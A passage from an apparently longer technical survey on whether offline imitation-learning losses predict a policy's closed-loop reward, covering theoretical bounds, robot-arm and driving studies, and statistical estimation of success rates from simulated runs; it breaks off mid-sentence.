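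Totalling the log loss over an expert's run also corrects a ranking from the previous section. There, the network that gave the expert's action probability 0.01 in the fatal cell and 0.99 elsewhere had a better average log loss than the one that gave it 0.98 everywhere. If the expert crosses the lake in 50 steps and passes the fatal cell once, the totals are about 5.1 for the first network and 1.0 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. The bound is still loose, since the second network matches the expert if it always plays its most probable action.

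So far L has been a property of a finished network. Whether training can make L small for long runs is a separate problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with the main advance on it. They use the Hellinger distance to measure how far apart the probability distributions over whole runs are, and show that minimising log loss keeps this distance small, so imitation need not get worse as the horizon grows.

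A simple case shows why the error need not grow with the horizon. Suppose training picks the policy with the lowest log loss on n recorded expert runs from K candidates, one of which is the deterministic expert itself. The expert has zero loss on its own runs, so the chosen policy must too. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction d of its runs has zero loss on all n recorded runs with probability at most (1 − d)ⁿ. Summing this probability over the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's d is at most ln(K/δ)/n and its lost reward is at most B times that. With a million candidates, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, d is at most 1.7%. This holds for runs of any length, because each run counts as one example however many decisions it contains.

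This result requires three conditions that often fail in practice. The first is that the same policy acts at every step. If training selects a separate policy for each step from k options, then K = kʰ, so ln K grows with h and the result depends on the horizon again.

The candidates must also include the expert. For example, a camera-based network cannot copy a planner that sees the full state of the game unless the image contains everything the planner uses. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies when interactive methods, which let the learner act during training, can avoid compounding errors in this case without excessive computation. A large neural network may come closer to the expert, but it makes K enormous. With a million 16-bit parameters, ln K is about 11 million, so by this crude count the guarantee is uninformative with fewer than 11 million runs. Measuring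 L on new expert runs avoids the need for this count.

The expert must also be deterministic. If it passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, even a perfect copy has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, at that decision. Only the excess over the expert's own log loss indicates a difference in behaviour. The general bound, from Pinsker's inequality, is weaker: B times the square root of half the excess. A total excess of 0.05 allows a loss of 16% of B instead of 5%. With human demonstrations, nobody knows the expert's log loss, so a tester cannot calculate the excess from the held-out log loss.

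The factor B matters for rare failures that lose a lot of reward. With the Pac-Man rewards described earlier, B is more than 1,000. Even if the policy copies the expert in 95% of runs, the bound allows its mean return to be over 50 points lower than the expert's.

### When actions are continuous

All of these bounds rely on the policy matching the expert's action exactly in most states. This makes sense for a chess move or one of four compass directions, but not for a steering angle. If the expert steers at 0.2000 and the network at 0.1998, that counts as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner gets within about 1/n of the expert's action after n samples, yet its expected share of exact matches is zero. The error rate is then 1, so the bound gives no useful limit. Log loss fails too, because a policy that spreads its probability smoothly over all angles gives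 any exact angle a probability of zero.

An alternative is to measure the distance between the learned policy's action and the expert's. Suppose that changing one action by a distance x never changes the learned policy's expected reward from then on by more than λ · x. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the lost reward is then at most λ times the total distance along an expert's run. But λ can be very large, because it depends on how the system responds to the learned policy after a small error.

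The proof applies even to systems that look harmless, where the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even if the expert is smooth and deterministic, any method that learns only from the expert's runs and returns a smooth, deterministic policy can, in the worst case, lose an amount of reward that grows as 1.05ʰ times the achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. At h = 100, that factor is about 130.

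The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the expert's data cannot tell apart. Two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe the state, and the policy adds a correction u to x₁. With one choice of the parameter in their construction, the next value of x₁ is

- in system A: 1.5·x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + u
- in system B: −0.875·x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + u.

The expert knows which system it is in and cancels both terms. In the demonstrations, however, x₁ is always 0, so they show only that u contains −0.75·x₂. The learner has to guess how to respond to x₁. If it adds a·x₁, an error in x₁ gets multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B. The error shrinks in A only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if a lies between −0.125 and 1.875. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error grow by 19% per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches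 1 in about 40 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems, but then the policy would not imitate the expert. (The full proof adds a region where the expert's action is hard to learn precisely, which is where the first small error comes from.)

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. During one training run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the validation loss fell while the deviation in actual runs rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried. The system was designed to be difficult, so the experiment does not show how often this happens on real robots, but it does show that lower validation loss does not always mean better runs.

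Their results also identify ways to avoid exponential growth in error. Knowing the dynamics would allow the learner to consider only policies that keep the system stable. Policies that are not smooth and deterministic can also do better. In the experiments, the exponential growth disappeared with action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions to be carried out before the state is observed again. Plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy also avoids the growth if the expert keeps the system stable and its states are sufficiently spread out, for instance because random noise disturbs its actions. But if the system is unstable without control, there are cases where no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it returns.

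This is consistent with the log-loss guarantee, which requires a policy that reproduces the expert's exact choices in nearly every run. That is feasible with discrete actions but impossible with a deterministic expert whose actions vary continuously. Rounding the steering angle to 100 levels would make the actions discrete, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

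Later work has pursued the proposed remedies without disputing the negative result. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the result that changing the learning procedure cannot remove the exponential growth, and studies changes to the policy's output and to how the expert collects data.

### Which losses bound the reward

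For a deterministic expert, the following guarantees hold. "Total" means the sum over one run, averaged over runs.

| Measured quantity | Condition | Most reward the policy can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong actions in the expert's runs, mᴱ | Returns lie in a range of width B | B · h · mᴱ |
| Share of wrong actions in the policy's own runs, mπ | One mistake costs at most u if the expert then takes over | u · h · mπ |
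| Total log loss in the expert's runs, L | Returns lie in a range of width B, and the policy draws actions from its own probabilities | B · (1 − exp(−L)) |
| Total distance between actions in the expert's runs | Changing one action by x changes the policy's later expected reward by at most λ · x | λ · total distance |

With continuous actions, only the last row is normally useful, and λ can't be determined from any loss on recorded data. Accuracy and log loss do bound the lost reward when actions are discrete, provided the test states come from complete runs of the expert and the tester multiplies the average by the length of the run. A held-out test set only estimates these averages, so the bound is also subject to sampling error.

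## What experiments show about loss and success

With continuous actions, a low loss on recorded data cannot guarantee a high reward unless the tester also knows how the system responds to small errors. The loss could still help an engineer decide which policies to try first if policies with a lower loss usually succeed more often. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly with robot arms and simulated cars.

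In these studies, a score on recorded states, such as accuracy or mean squared error (MSE), is called open-loop because the policy's outputs do not affect which state it receives next. Return and success rate are closed-loop scores.

Most of the studies report a correlation between loss and success. Spearman's ρ compares rankings, and is +1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's r measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. Error should be low where success is high, so a good open-loop error score has a correlation with success close to −1.

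### Four kinds of policy on one robot arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured the correlation between validation loss and success on a real robot, a low-cost arm called the SO-101. The study is a single-author preprint from a Danish company, fysical.ai. The arm had to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket.

Cowling compared four kinds of policy, all of which output a "chunk" of several actions at a time. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned only from human demonstrations, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from networks that other developers had already trained. The policies learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, and Cowling scored them on 25 others. One version of Diffusion Policy learned from the full recordings, and another learned from recordings trimmed to remove the idle time before the person first moved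 the arm.

The main open-loop score was action error, the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated joint commands over the steps the robot would carry out before predicting again. Cowling compared the scores of 82 checkpoints (saved copies of a network) with the results of 930 runs from ten ball placements.

| Policy | ρ between action error and success | ρ expected from the number of demonstrations alone | ρ among policies with the same number of demonstrations |
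|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Within each kind of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often. But extra demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would correlate even if the error contained no information beyond the number of demonstrations. To measure this effect, Cowling simulated results in which a policy's chance of success depended only on its number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, no correlation was distinguishable from zero. Ranking the policies by their number of demonstrations would therefore have worked about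 as well as ranking them by error.

The last column is fairly weak evidence. Most checkpoints had only ten runs, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, which could easily hide a modest correlation.

Loss on the training demonstrations was a misleading way to compare policies trained on different amounts of data. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the policies trained on the least data had the lowest training loss, even though they also had the lowest success rates. For ACT, the correlation between training loss and success rate was +0.86.

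Ranking different kinds of policy by action error put them in almost exactly the wrong order. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90. With only five items, a random order would be at least this close to a complete reversal about 4% of the time. The comparison is also not quite fair, because errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. Still, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

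### An arm that never starts

That policy left the arm in its rest pose in 96% of its runs. SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of runs and the trimmed Diffusion Policy in 9%, while ACT and π0.5 always started. Recorded demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the person demonstrating always moves the arm eventually.

A policy that never moves the arm can score well on the held-out demonstrations, which have about 535 frames each. Suppose the arm is at rest for the first 30 frames, and the person gives the first movement command in the 30th. A policy that predicts "stay still" whenever the arm is at rest, and is correct everywhere else, makes one mistake in about 535 frames. When this policy controls the robot, the arm starts at rest, so the policy keeps predicting "stay still" and never reaches the frames where it would have moved correctly.

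Trimming the idle time from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The open-loop scores did not show this improvement. The new policies scored slightly worse on trimmed held-out recordings than the old ones had on the full recordings, although the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Action error also failed to reflect differences between training runs. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

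Lighting was part of the problem, because the room was dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations. In a separate test with brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this weakness either, because they would have come from the original, brighter conditions.

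Action error was much more closely related to success once the arm moved than to whether it moved at all. For SmolVLA, its correlation was −0.81 with success among runs that started and −0.18 with how often the arm started. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only policy types that Cowling scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), and so were their success rates among runs that started (71% and 73%). Overall, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%, almost entirely because SmolVLA so often failed to start.

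The figure of −0.81 covers policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, so the amount of data may explain much of it, as it does for the correlations in the table. All the results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, so Cowling describes them as a detailed case study rather than a general law.

### Loss and success during training

In ordinary supervised learning, engineers often keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, called validation loss. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this rule on simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations. They ran checkpoints from throughout training 50 times each, then compared the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss to the one that succeeded most often.

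In one task, an arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of runs, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. In another task, two arms had to move a hammer from one container to another, and the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The experiment set aside 30% of the demonstrations for validation instead of the usual 10%, so a shortage of validation data probably doesn't explain the gap. The figures for the best checkpoints are somewhat too high, because each is the largest of about 40 noisy estimates. But with 50 runs the standard error is at most 7 percentage points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 78 points.

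The validation loss reached its minimum early, between epochs 100 and 300 (an epoch is a fixed number of training steps). Success kept rising long afterwards, even as the loss rose substantially. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between what training optimises and what the evaluation measures.

The networks' confidence may be part of the mechanism. Their networks output a probability distribution made of several bell curves, but during runs the program replaces each curve's learned width with a tiny fixed one. Success then depends on where the curves are centred, whereas a log loss also depends on their learned widths. For a single bell curve with width σ, centred a distance x from the expert's action, the log loss is x²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant. If training reduces x from 0.05 to 0.03 and σ from 0.1 to 0.01, the action gets closer to the expert's, but the loss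 rises by about 2.1.

Diffusion policies have a related problem. Training adds noise to demonstrated actions, and the network learns to remove it. The loss measures how well the network does this at every noise level, but to choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in a series of steps. SmolVLA uses a similar method called flow matching.

Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from different stages of training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same period, action error stayed roughly level with little data and fell by up to 29% with 200 demonstrations. According to Cowling, the network increasingly pulls noisy inputs towards actions it has memorised. This is often wrong for a partly noisy version of a new action, so the loss rises, but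 the full series of denoising steps still ends at a familiar action that suits the situation. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training after 10% of the planned training steps, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. For ACT, whose loss is itself an action error, the two measures agreed.

Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so these results do not show that success improved as action error fell. Some evidence for this comes from a simulation study, *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared five checkpoints saved after 20,000 to 100,000 training steps. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who defined critical states.) Ranking the checkpoints by the MSE of their predicted actions gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. The error of a policy's output actions therefore appears to be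 a better guide than its training objective when choosing how long to train.

Even so, success can swing sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Block and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, traced such swings in behaviour cloning to the small random changes that each training update makes to a network. These changes barely affect the cloning loss, but an unstable system amplifies them over a run. If errors grow by 19% per step, as in the two-system example from the previous section, a difference of 0.0001 between the actions of two checkpoints grows to more than 0.5 within 50 steps. The MSE uses the square of that initial difference, which is only 0.00000001.

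Block and colleagues found that averaging the network's weights over many updates was an effective remedy. Cowling compared 11 pairs of policies trained with and without averaging, and action error within each pair differed by at most 1.5%. On the robot, π0.5 and the trimmed Diffusion Policy behaved much the same with or without averaging. The two Diffusion Policy networks trained on full recordings with averaging started in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 for those trained without it. The policies in each pair came from separate training runs, so averaging may not have caused this difference, but action error did not reflect it in any case.

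### Predicting a driver and driving

Earlier work found similar results for cars. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They scored each network at up to 11 points during training and let it drive to set destinations in traffic. In a town and weather that the networks had not seen, the correlation between steering MSE and success had a magnitude of only 0.39 among the better half of the models by open-loop score. Leaving out the worst models often weakens a correlation, but an engineer choosing among good candidates also compares only the better models.

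Two of their networks had the same steering MSE in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The two networks' predictions looked similar over time, except that the first made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which barely raised its average error over the whole drive.

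MSE also ignores the order of errors. A car that alternates between steering 1° too far left and 1° too far right stays near its lane, while a car that always steers 1° too far left drifts off the road, yet both have the same MSE. Codevilla and colleagues tried to catch such drift with a score that adds up errors over consecutive steps, but were surprised to find that it did not improve on plain absolute error.

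Simpler changes did help. Absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than MSE, had a correlation of 0.61 with success. A score based only on whether the network steered in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight ahead) reached 0.65. A third score, based on how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle, reached 0.64. In 12 comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data, the network that drove best had the best result on this third score 10 times and on MSE 6 times.

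Changing the test data helped even more. Adding images from two side-facing cameras to the test set raised the correlation for ordinary MSE from 0.39 to 0.77. Adding random disturbances to the expert's steering instead raised it to 0.54. The side cameras show the road roughly as it would look if the car had turned off course, so the test includes situations like those a policy's mistakes would cause. DAgger gets such states by letting the policy drive, but here they came from the recordings.

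Dauner and colleagues returned to the comparison using nuPlan, a benchmark for planning a car's path. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), they argue that predicting where the recorded driver went and driving well are separate tasks that should have separate solutions. The two can conflict. Suppose the recorded driver waits two seconds at a junction and then drives on at 10 metres per second. A planner that waits four seconds and then does the same will stay 20 metres behind the recording. Its open-loop error will be large, although both may have driven safely.

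### Open-loop scores that predict success better

A robot arm can carry a bottle across a table along many paths, but the gripper has to line up closely with the bottle to grasp it. Huang and colleagues therefore count errors only in the short stretches that decide the outcome. An AI agent follows fixed instructions to mark these stretches in each demonstration video, looking for purposeful contact, precise work near a target, and visibly difficult or risky movements. Their score, critical interval MSE, also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would during a run and allows for small timing differences.

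Across 27 policies in a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks, critical interval MSE had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary MSE over whole recordings. The policy with the lowest ordinary MSE had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which had the lowest critical interval MSE. Restricting ordinary MSE to the marked intervals, without the score's other changes, gave a correlation of −0.78. The marks did not have to be exact, since the correlation stayed stable until the intervals were shifted by more than about 40% of their length.

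The advantage of critical interval MSE over ordinary MSE depended on how the policies differed. For five policies trained on 20% to 100% of the data, ordinary MSE gave almost the reverse of the correct order (+0.90), while critical interval MSE gave −0.70. The two did about equally well when the simulated scenes had new backgrounds and table textures (−0.68 and −0.66), but critical interval MSE did much better on tasks absent from the training data (−0.69, compared with −0.36).

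On a real arm, they compared four policies in each of eight settings. In the four settings where the same people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, critical interval MSE ranked the policies perfectly three times and ordinary MSE once. The results were less consistent when different people had recorded the test demonstrations, and in one of those settings both scores had a correlation of +0.40 with performance. A random ranking of four policies is correct one time in 24, so the result from any single setting is weak evidence. The policies also differed in how many combinations of object and environment they had trained on, and given Cowling's results, ranking them by that number would be a useful baseline.

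Huang and colleagues do not propose replacing runs with their score. The score can be inaccurate for a policy that solves the task in a way the demonstrations do not show, and they consider it less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory. It would probably also fail to detect Cowling's motionless arms, since an arm at rest does none of the things the agent checks for.

A different kind of score worked in a study with a five-fingered robot hand. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 281 policies in about 1,700 real trials. The hand had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. The researchers calculated 67 open-loop scores and counted a correlation as reliable only if it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons and kept its sign no matter which single policy they left out.

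Five scores passed, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. All five measure how short, direct and smooth the policy's predicted path is, and they agree so closely that they amount to a single score. Policies whose predictions jittered from frame to frame tended to hover at the socket or miss it. Across the same 21 checkpoints, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success.

The result holds only for the insertion step and for one family of policies. No score reliably predicted how often the hand would pick up the connector, perhaps because those failures begin at first contact, which a replayed recording does not reproduce. Smoothness scores also have a weakness, since a policy that predicted no movement would have a speed and path length of zero, the best possible values. Abbas and colleagues conclude that such scores can help shortlist policies for testing but cannot replace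 trials on the robot.

### Losses inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning algorithms often minimise a loss too, and it can also improve without any gain in reward.

One common example is the Bellman error. Many algorithms train a network to estimate the expected reward from each state. The value error, the difference between this estimate and the truth, is usually impossible to measure because the truth is unknown. The Bellman error, which is easier to compute, is the difference between the estimate for one state and the average, over possible outcomes, of the next reward plus the estimate for the following state. If it is zero at every step of a run with a fixed end, all the estimates are correct. But Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a small Bellman error is a poor indicator of a small value error.

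Suppose a corridor has 100 cells, and a robot that enters it always reaches the far end, where it succeeds with probability 0.55. The true value of every cell is then 0.55. One network estimates 0.95 everywhere. Because neighbouring estimates are equal, its Bellman error is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 0.40, so the average is 0.004. Another network alternates between 0.59 and 0.51. Its estimates are only 0.04 from the truth, but its average Bellman error is about 0.08. The first network's average Bellman error is therefore about 20 times smaller, although its value error is ten times larger.

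Missing data makes the problem worse. If the recordings do not include the last step, the first network has a Bellman error of exactly zero, as does any other network that gives every cell the same estimate. A wrong estimate matters when it changes a decision. If a second corridor has a true value of 0.90 and the network estimates it correctly, the robot will still choose the first corridor, because the network estimates that one at 0.95, and the robot's chance of success will drop by 0.35.

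In model-based reinforcement learning, the program learns a model that predicts the next state, then uses it to plan. Training usually maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states, which is the same as minimising log loss. Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models with a higher likelihood do not always lead to better control.

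For example, one route might succeed 80% of the time and another 5%, with 999 recorded attempts on the good route and one on the bad route. Model A predicts 80% for the good route but 95% for the bad one. Model B predicts 70% and 5%. Averaged over this mix of attempts, the expected log loss exceeds that of a perfect model by about 0.003 for A and 0.026 for B, so A scores much better. But a planner that uses A always takes the bad route and succeeds 5% of the time, while a planner that uses B succeeds 80% of the time. A planner picks the option with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to end up in states where the model overestimates the reward, however rare they are in the data.

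### Token loss and language-model agents

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and their loss is usually the average log loss per token. When a language model works as an agent, for example by writing commands for a computer, a run can contain thousands of tokens, but only a few may determine whether the run succeeds.

Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens, and its success depends only on the one that determines whether it deletes the right file. If further training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.99, the success rate almost doubles, but the average loss per token falls by only 0.00014. A model that learns to match the phrasing of its training texts more closely could lower the loss far more without completing any more tasks.

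The log-loss bound from the previous section is of little help here because it requires a deterministic expert, and people can word the same plan in many ways. Block and colleagues found the same amplification of small training changes when language models generate text, where each token becomes part of the input for the next. But their experiments did not measure whether an agent completes a task, and the robot and driving studies cannot show how closely token loss tracks an agent's success.

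## Estimating expected reward from simulated runs

An engineer can estimate a policy's success rate, or any other expected reward, by running the policy many times in a simulator. The policy's loss on recorded decisions leaves that rate uncertain.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy. Its weights stay the same in every run, and so does the rule that turns its outputs into actions.
2. Fix the start state and the horizon h. If start states vary in practice, fix their distribution and draw a new one for each run.
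3. Choose an error ε and a failure probability δ, and compute the number of runs n from them.
4. Simulate n runs, each with fresh random numbers.
5. Record the return of each run and average the n returns.
6. Report the average together with ε and δ, for example "0.83 ± 0.05 with 95% confidence".

A horizon that is too short changes the estimate, as in the corridor. For Frozen Lake, Chakraborty and colleagues confirmed that 1,000 steps are enough, because the optimal policy won 93% of simulated games, the same share that exact model checking gives with no step limit. PRISM limits each path to 10,000 steps by default, according to its manual, and reports an error if a path reaches the limit before the property is decided.

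The runs must also be independent, and whether they are can depend on the claim. Chakraborty and colleagues played 100 games on each of 1,000 random layouts. All 100,000 games are independent for estimating the average over those particular layouts, and the bound derived below puts the estimate within 0.4 percentage points of the true average at 95% confidence. But games on the same layout are not independent when the claim is about new layouts, because an easy layout raises the results of all 100 of its games. Only the 1,000 layout averages are then independent, and the bound widens to 4.3 points.

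### How many runs a guarantee needs

Chakraborty and colleagues use the following theorem. Suppose the return of every possible run lies between a and b. If

n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

then the average return of n independent runs differs from the expected reward by ε or more with probability at most δ.

The proof needs one result from probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the returns and J their common mean, the expected reward. The inequality bounds the chance that the average comes out too high:

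P(average − J ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²).

The derivation starts with any λ > 0. The average is too high by at least ε exactly when the product of the n factors exp(λ(Xᵢ − J)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of the product divided by exp(λnε). Because the runs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means. By Hoeffding's lemma, each of these means is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8), whatever the distribution of returns between a and b. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²(b − a)²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε/(b − a)² minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

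The same bound holds for an average that is too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the theorem. For returns of 0 or 1, Budde and colleagues call it the Okamoto bound, after Okamoto's 1959 proof.

| Range of returns, b − a | ε | δ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
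| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1,659 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 1,300 | 10 | 0.05 | 31,172 |

Increasing precision takes far more extra runs than increasing confidence. Making ε five times smaller multiplies the number of runs by 25, while making δ a hundred times smaller multiplies it by only 2.25.

The range b − a has to cover every possible run, including very unlikely ones. In Pac-Man with a limit of 300 steps, the worst return is −800, for a player who eats nothing and meets a ghost on the last step. Ignoring pills and the steps taken to win, the best is 500, which gives the range of 1,300 in the table. Each pill can add up to 9 points, because eating it earns 10 and takes at least one step. With 50 pills the range is 1,750, and keeping the error within 10 points takes about 56,500 runs, even if the returns of nearly all real games fall within a much narrower range. An engineer who only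 needs the probability of winning can record 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which reduces the range to 1.

When the extreme returns are hard to work out, Budde and colleagues bound the return by multiplying the largest reward for a single state by the number of states a run can visit. This bound always holds when rewards are never negative, but it can be very loose. For returns of 0 or 1, they recommend replacing the Okamoto bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact binomial method that needs at most 9,701 runs where the Okamoto bound needs 18,445.

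### Why the number of states does not matter

The derivation doesn't depend on the size of the model, because each run contributes only a single number. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.827 in both a model with three states and a model with 10¹⁶, then 738 simulated results from either model have the same distribution, and their averages are equally accurate. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as precise in a country of one million as in a country of 100 million.

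A larger model can still take longer to simulate if its runs have more steps or each step takes more computation. The estimate also covers only the chosen start state or distribution of start states, whereas the exact calculation gives a value for every state in the model.

### Are 100 runs enough?

Chakraborty and colleagues remark that the theorem usually requires more runs than necessary. They simulated the optimal policy n times for each n from 1 to 100 on the Frozen Lake layout where its expected reward is 0.827, and plotted the average rewards. They concluded that fewer than 100 simulations give a good approximation.

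At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.136. An engineer who saw 83 successes in 100 runs and knew nothing else could therefore conclude only that the true success rate is between about 0.69 and 0.97, a range that includes both poor and excellent policies.

Typical errors are much smaller. The standard deviation of the average is √(0.827 · 0.173/100), or about 0.038, so roughly four in five estimates from 100 runs fall within 0.05 of the true value. The plot matches this calculation. But the calculation uses the true value, which Chakraborty and colleagues knew from exact model checking. In Pac-Man, where simulation is the only option, nobody can check whether a particular estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. The plot shows close estimates for only one layout, so it does not reduce the number of runs that a guarantee requires.

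### Testing a threshold

Sometimes we only need to know whether a policy's success probability p reaches a required level, such as 0.8. If the first 20 runs all fail, there is little point in completing another 718. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Younes and Simmons brought to model checking, updates the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough to decide.

The engineer chooses a value above the threshold that should pass and one below it that should fail, here 0.9 and 0.7. After N runs with S successes, the test computes how much more likely these results are if p = 0.9 than if p = 0.7:

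T = (0.9ˢ · 0.1ᴺ⁻ˢ) / (0.7ˢ · 0.3ᴺ⁻ˢ).

Each success multiplies T by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure divides it by 3. The policy passes when T reaches (1 − α)/β and fails when T drops to α/(1 − β), where α is the acceptable probability of failing a good policy and β is the acceptable probability of passing a bad one. For α = β = 0.05, these limits are 19 and 1/19.

The policy fails the test if the first three runs fail, which brings T down to 1/27, and passes if the first twelve succeed, which brings T up to 20.4. With a single early failure, it needs 17 successes to pass, or 18 runs in all. On average, the test takes about 25 runs if p = 0.9 and about 20 if p = 0.7. A test with a fixed number of runs based on Hoeffding's inequality, which passes the policy if at least 80% of runs succeed, needs 150 runs for the same error limits.

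The limits work because any series of results that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as likely when p = 0.9 as when p = 0.7. Summed over all such series, the probability of passing a policy with p = 0.7 is therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3%. This is slightly above the 5% requested, but Wald showed that the two error probabilities together cannot exceed α + β. In practice both are often lower than requested. Legay and Delahaye give an example that tests p = 0.5 against p = 0.3 with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The error probabilities were guaranteed to be at most 0.222 and 0.125, and the error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 0.175 and 0.082.

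These error limits apply only if p is at least 0.9 or at most 0.7. The values in between form the indifference region, where the engineer has agreed to accept either verdict. The optimal Frozen Lake policy has a p of 0.827, which meets the required level of 0.8, but this test would fail it about 40% of the time. Narrowing the region to between 0.78 and 0.82 would make the error limits apply to this policy, but the test would then take several hundred runs on average.

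*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) shows that every test has some weakness when p is very close to the threshold. The SPRT may give a wrong verdict. Tests based on a confidence interval may give no verdict, because the threshold falls inside the interval. Other sequential tests always reach a verdict and keep their error limits, but may need a very large number of runs. With 5% error limits, one fixed-size test in the paper's comparison needs 600 runs to reach a verdict reliably when p is 0.1 from the threshold, and 59,915 when p is 0.01 away.

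### Comparing two policies

The simplest way to compare two policies is to bound each one separately. In the Pac-Man experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, plain Monte Carlo tree search won 55% of 100 games, and a version that used a neural network to rule out dangerous moves won 87% of 100. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can fail with probability at most 0.025, which gives an error of 14.8 percentage points per policy. The difference of 32 points is then uncertain by almost 30, so the version with the neural network is better, but possibly by only 2 points.

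If the two sets of games are independent, bounding the difference directly is more precise. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require identical distributions, so it applies to all 200 games at once. With n runs per policy and returns in [0, 1], the error in the difference is at most √(ln(2/δ)/n), here 0.192. The advantage is therefore at least 12 points. Smaller differences need far more runs to detect, and estimating a difference to within 2 points takes 9,223 runs per policy.

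Much of the uncertainty comes from one policy having easier games than the other. An engineer can reduce it by giving both policies the same random numbers. In this version of Pac-Man, the ghosts move at random and ignore the player, so both policies can face the same ghost routes in game 1, the same new routes in game 2, and so on. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) credits this technique, known as common random numbers, to Kahn and Marshall (1953).

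If the returns of the two policies have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

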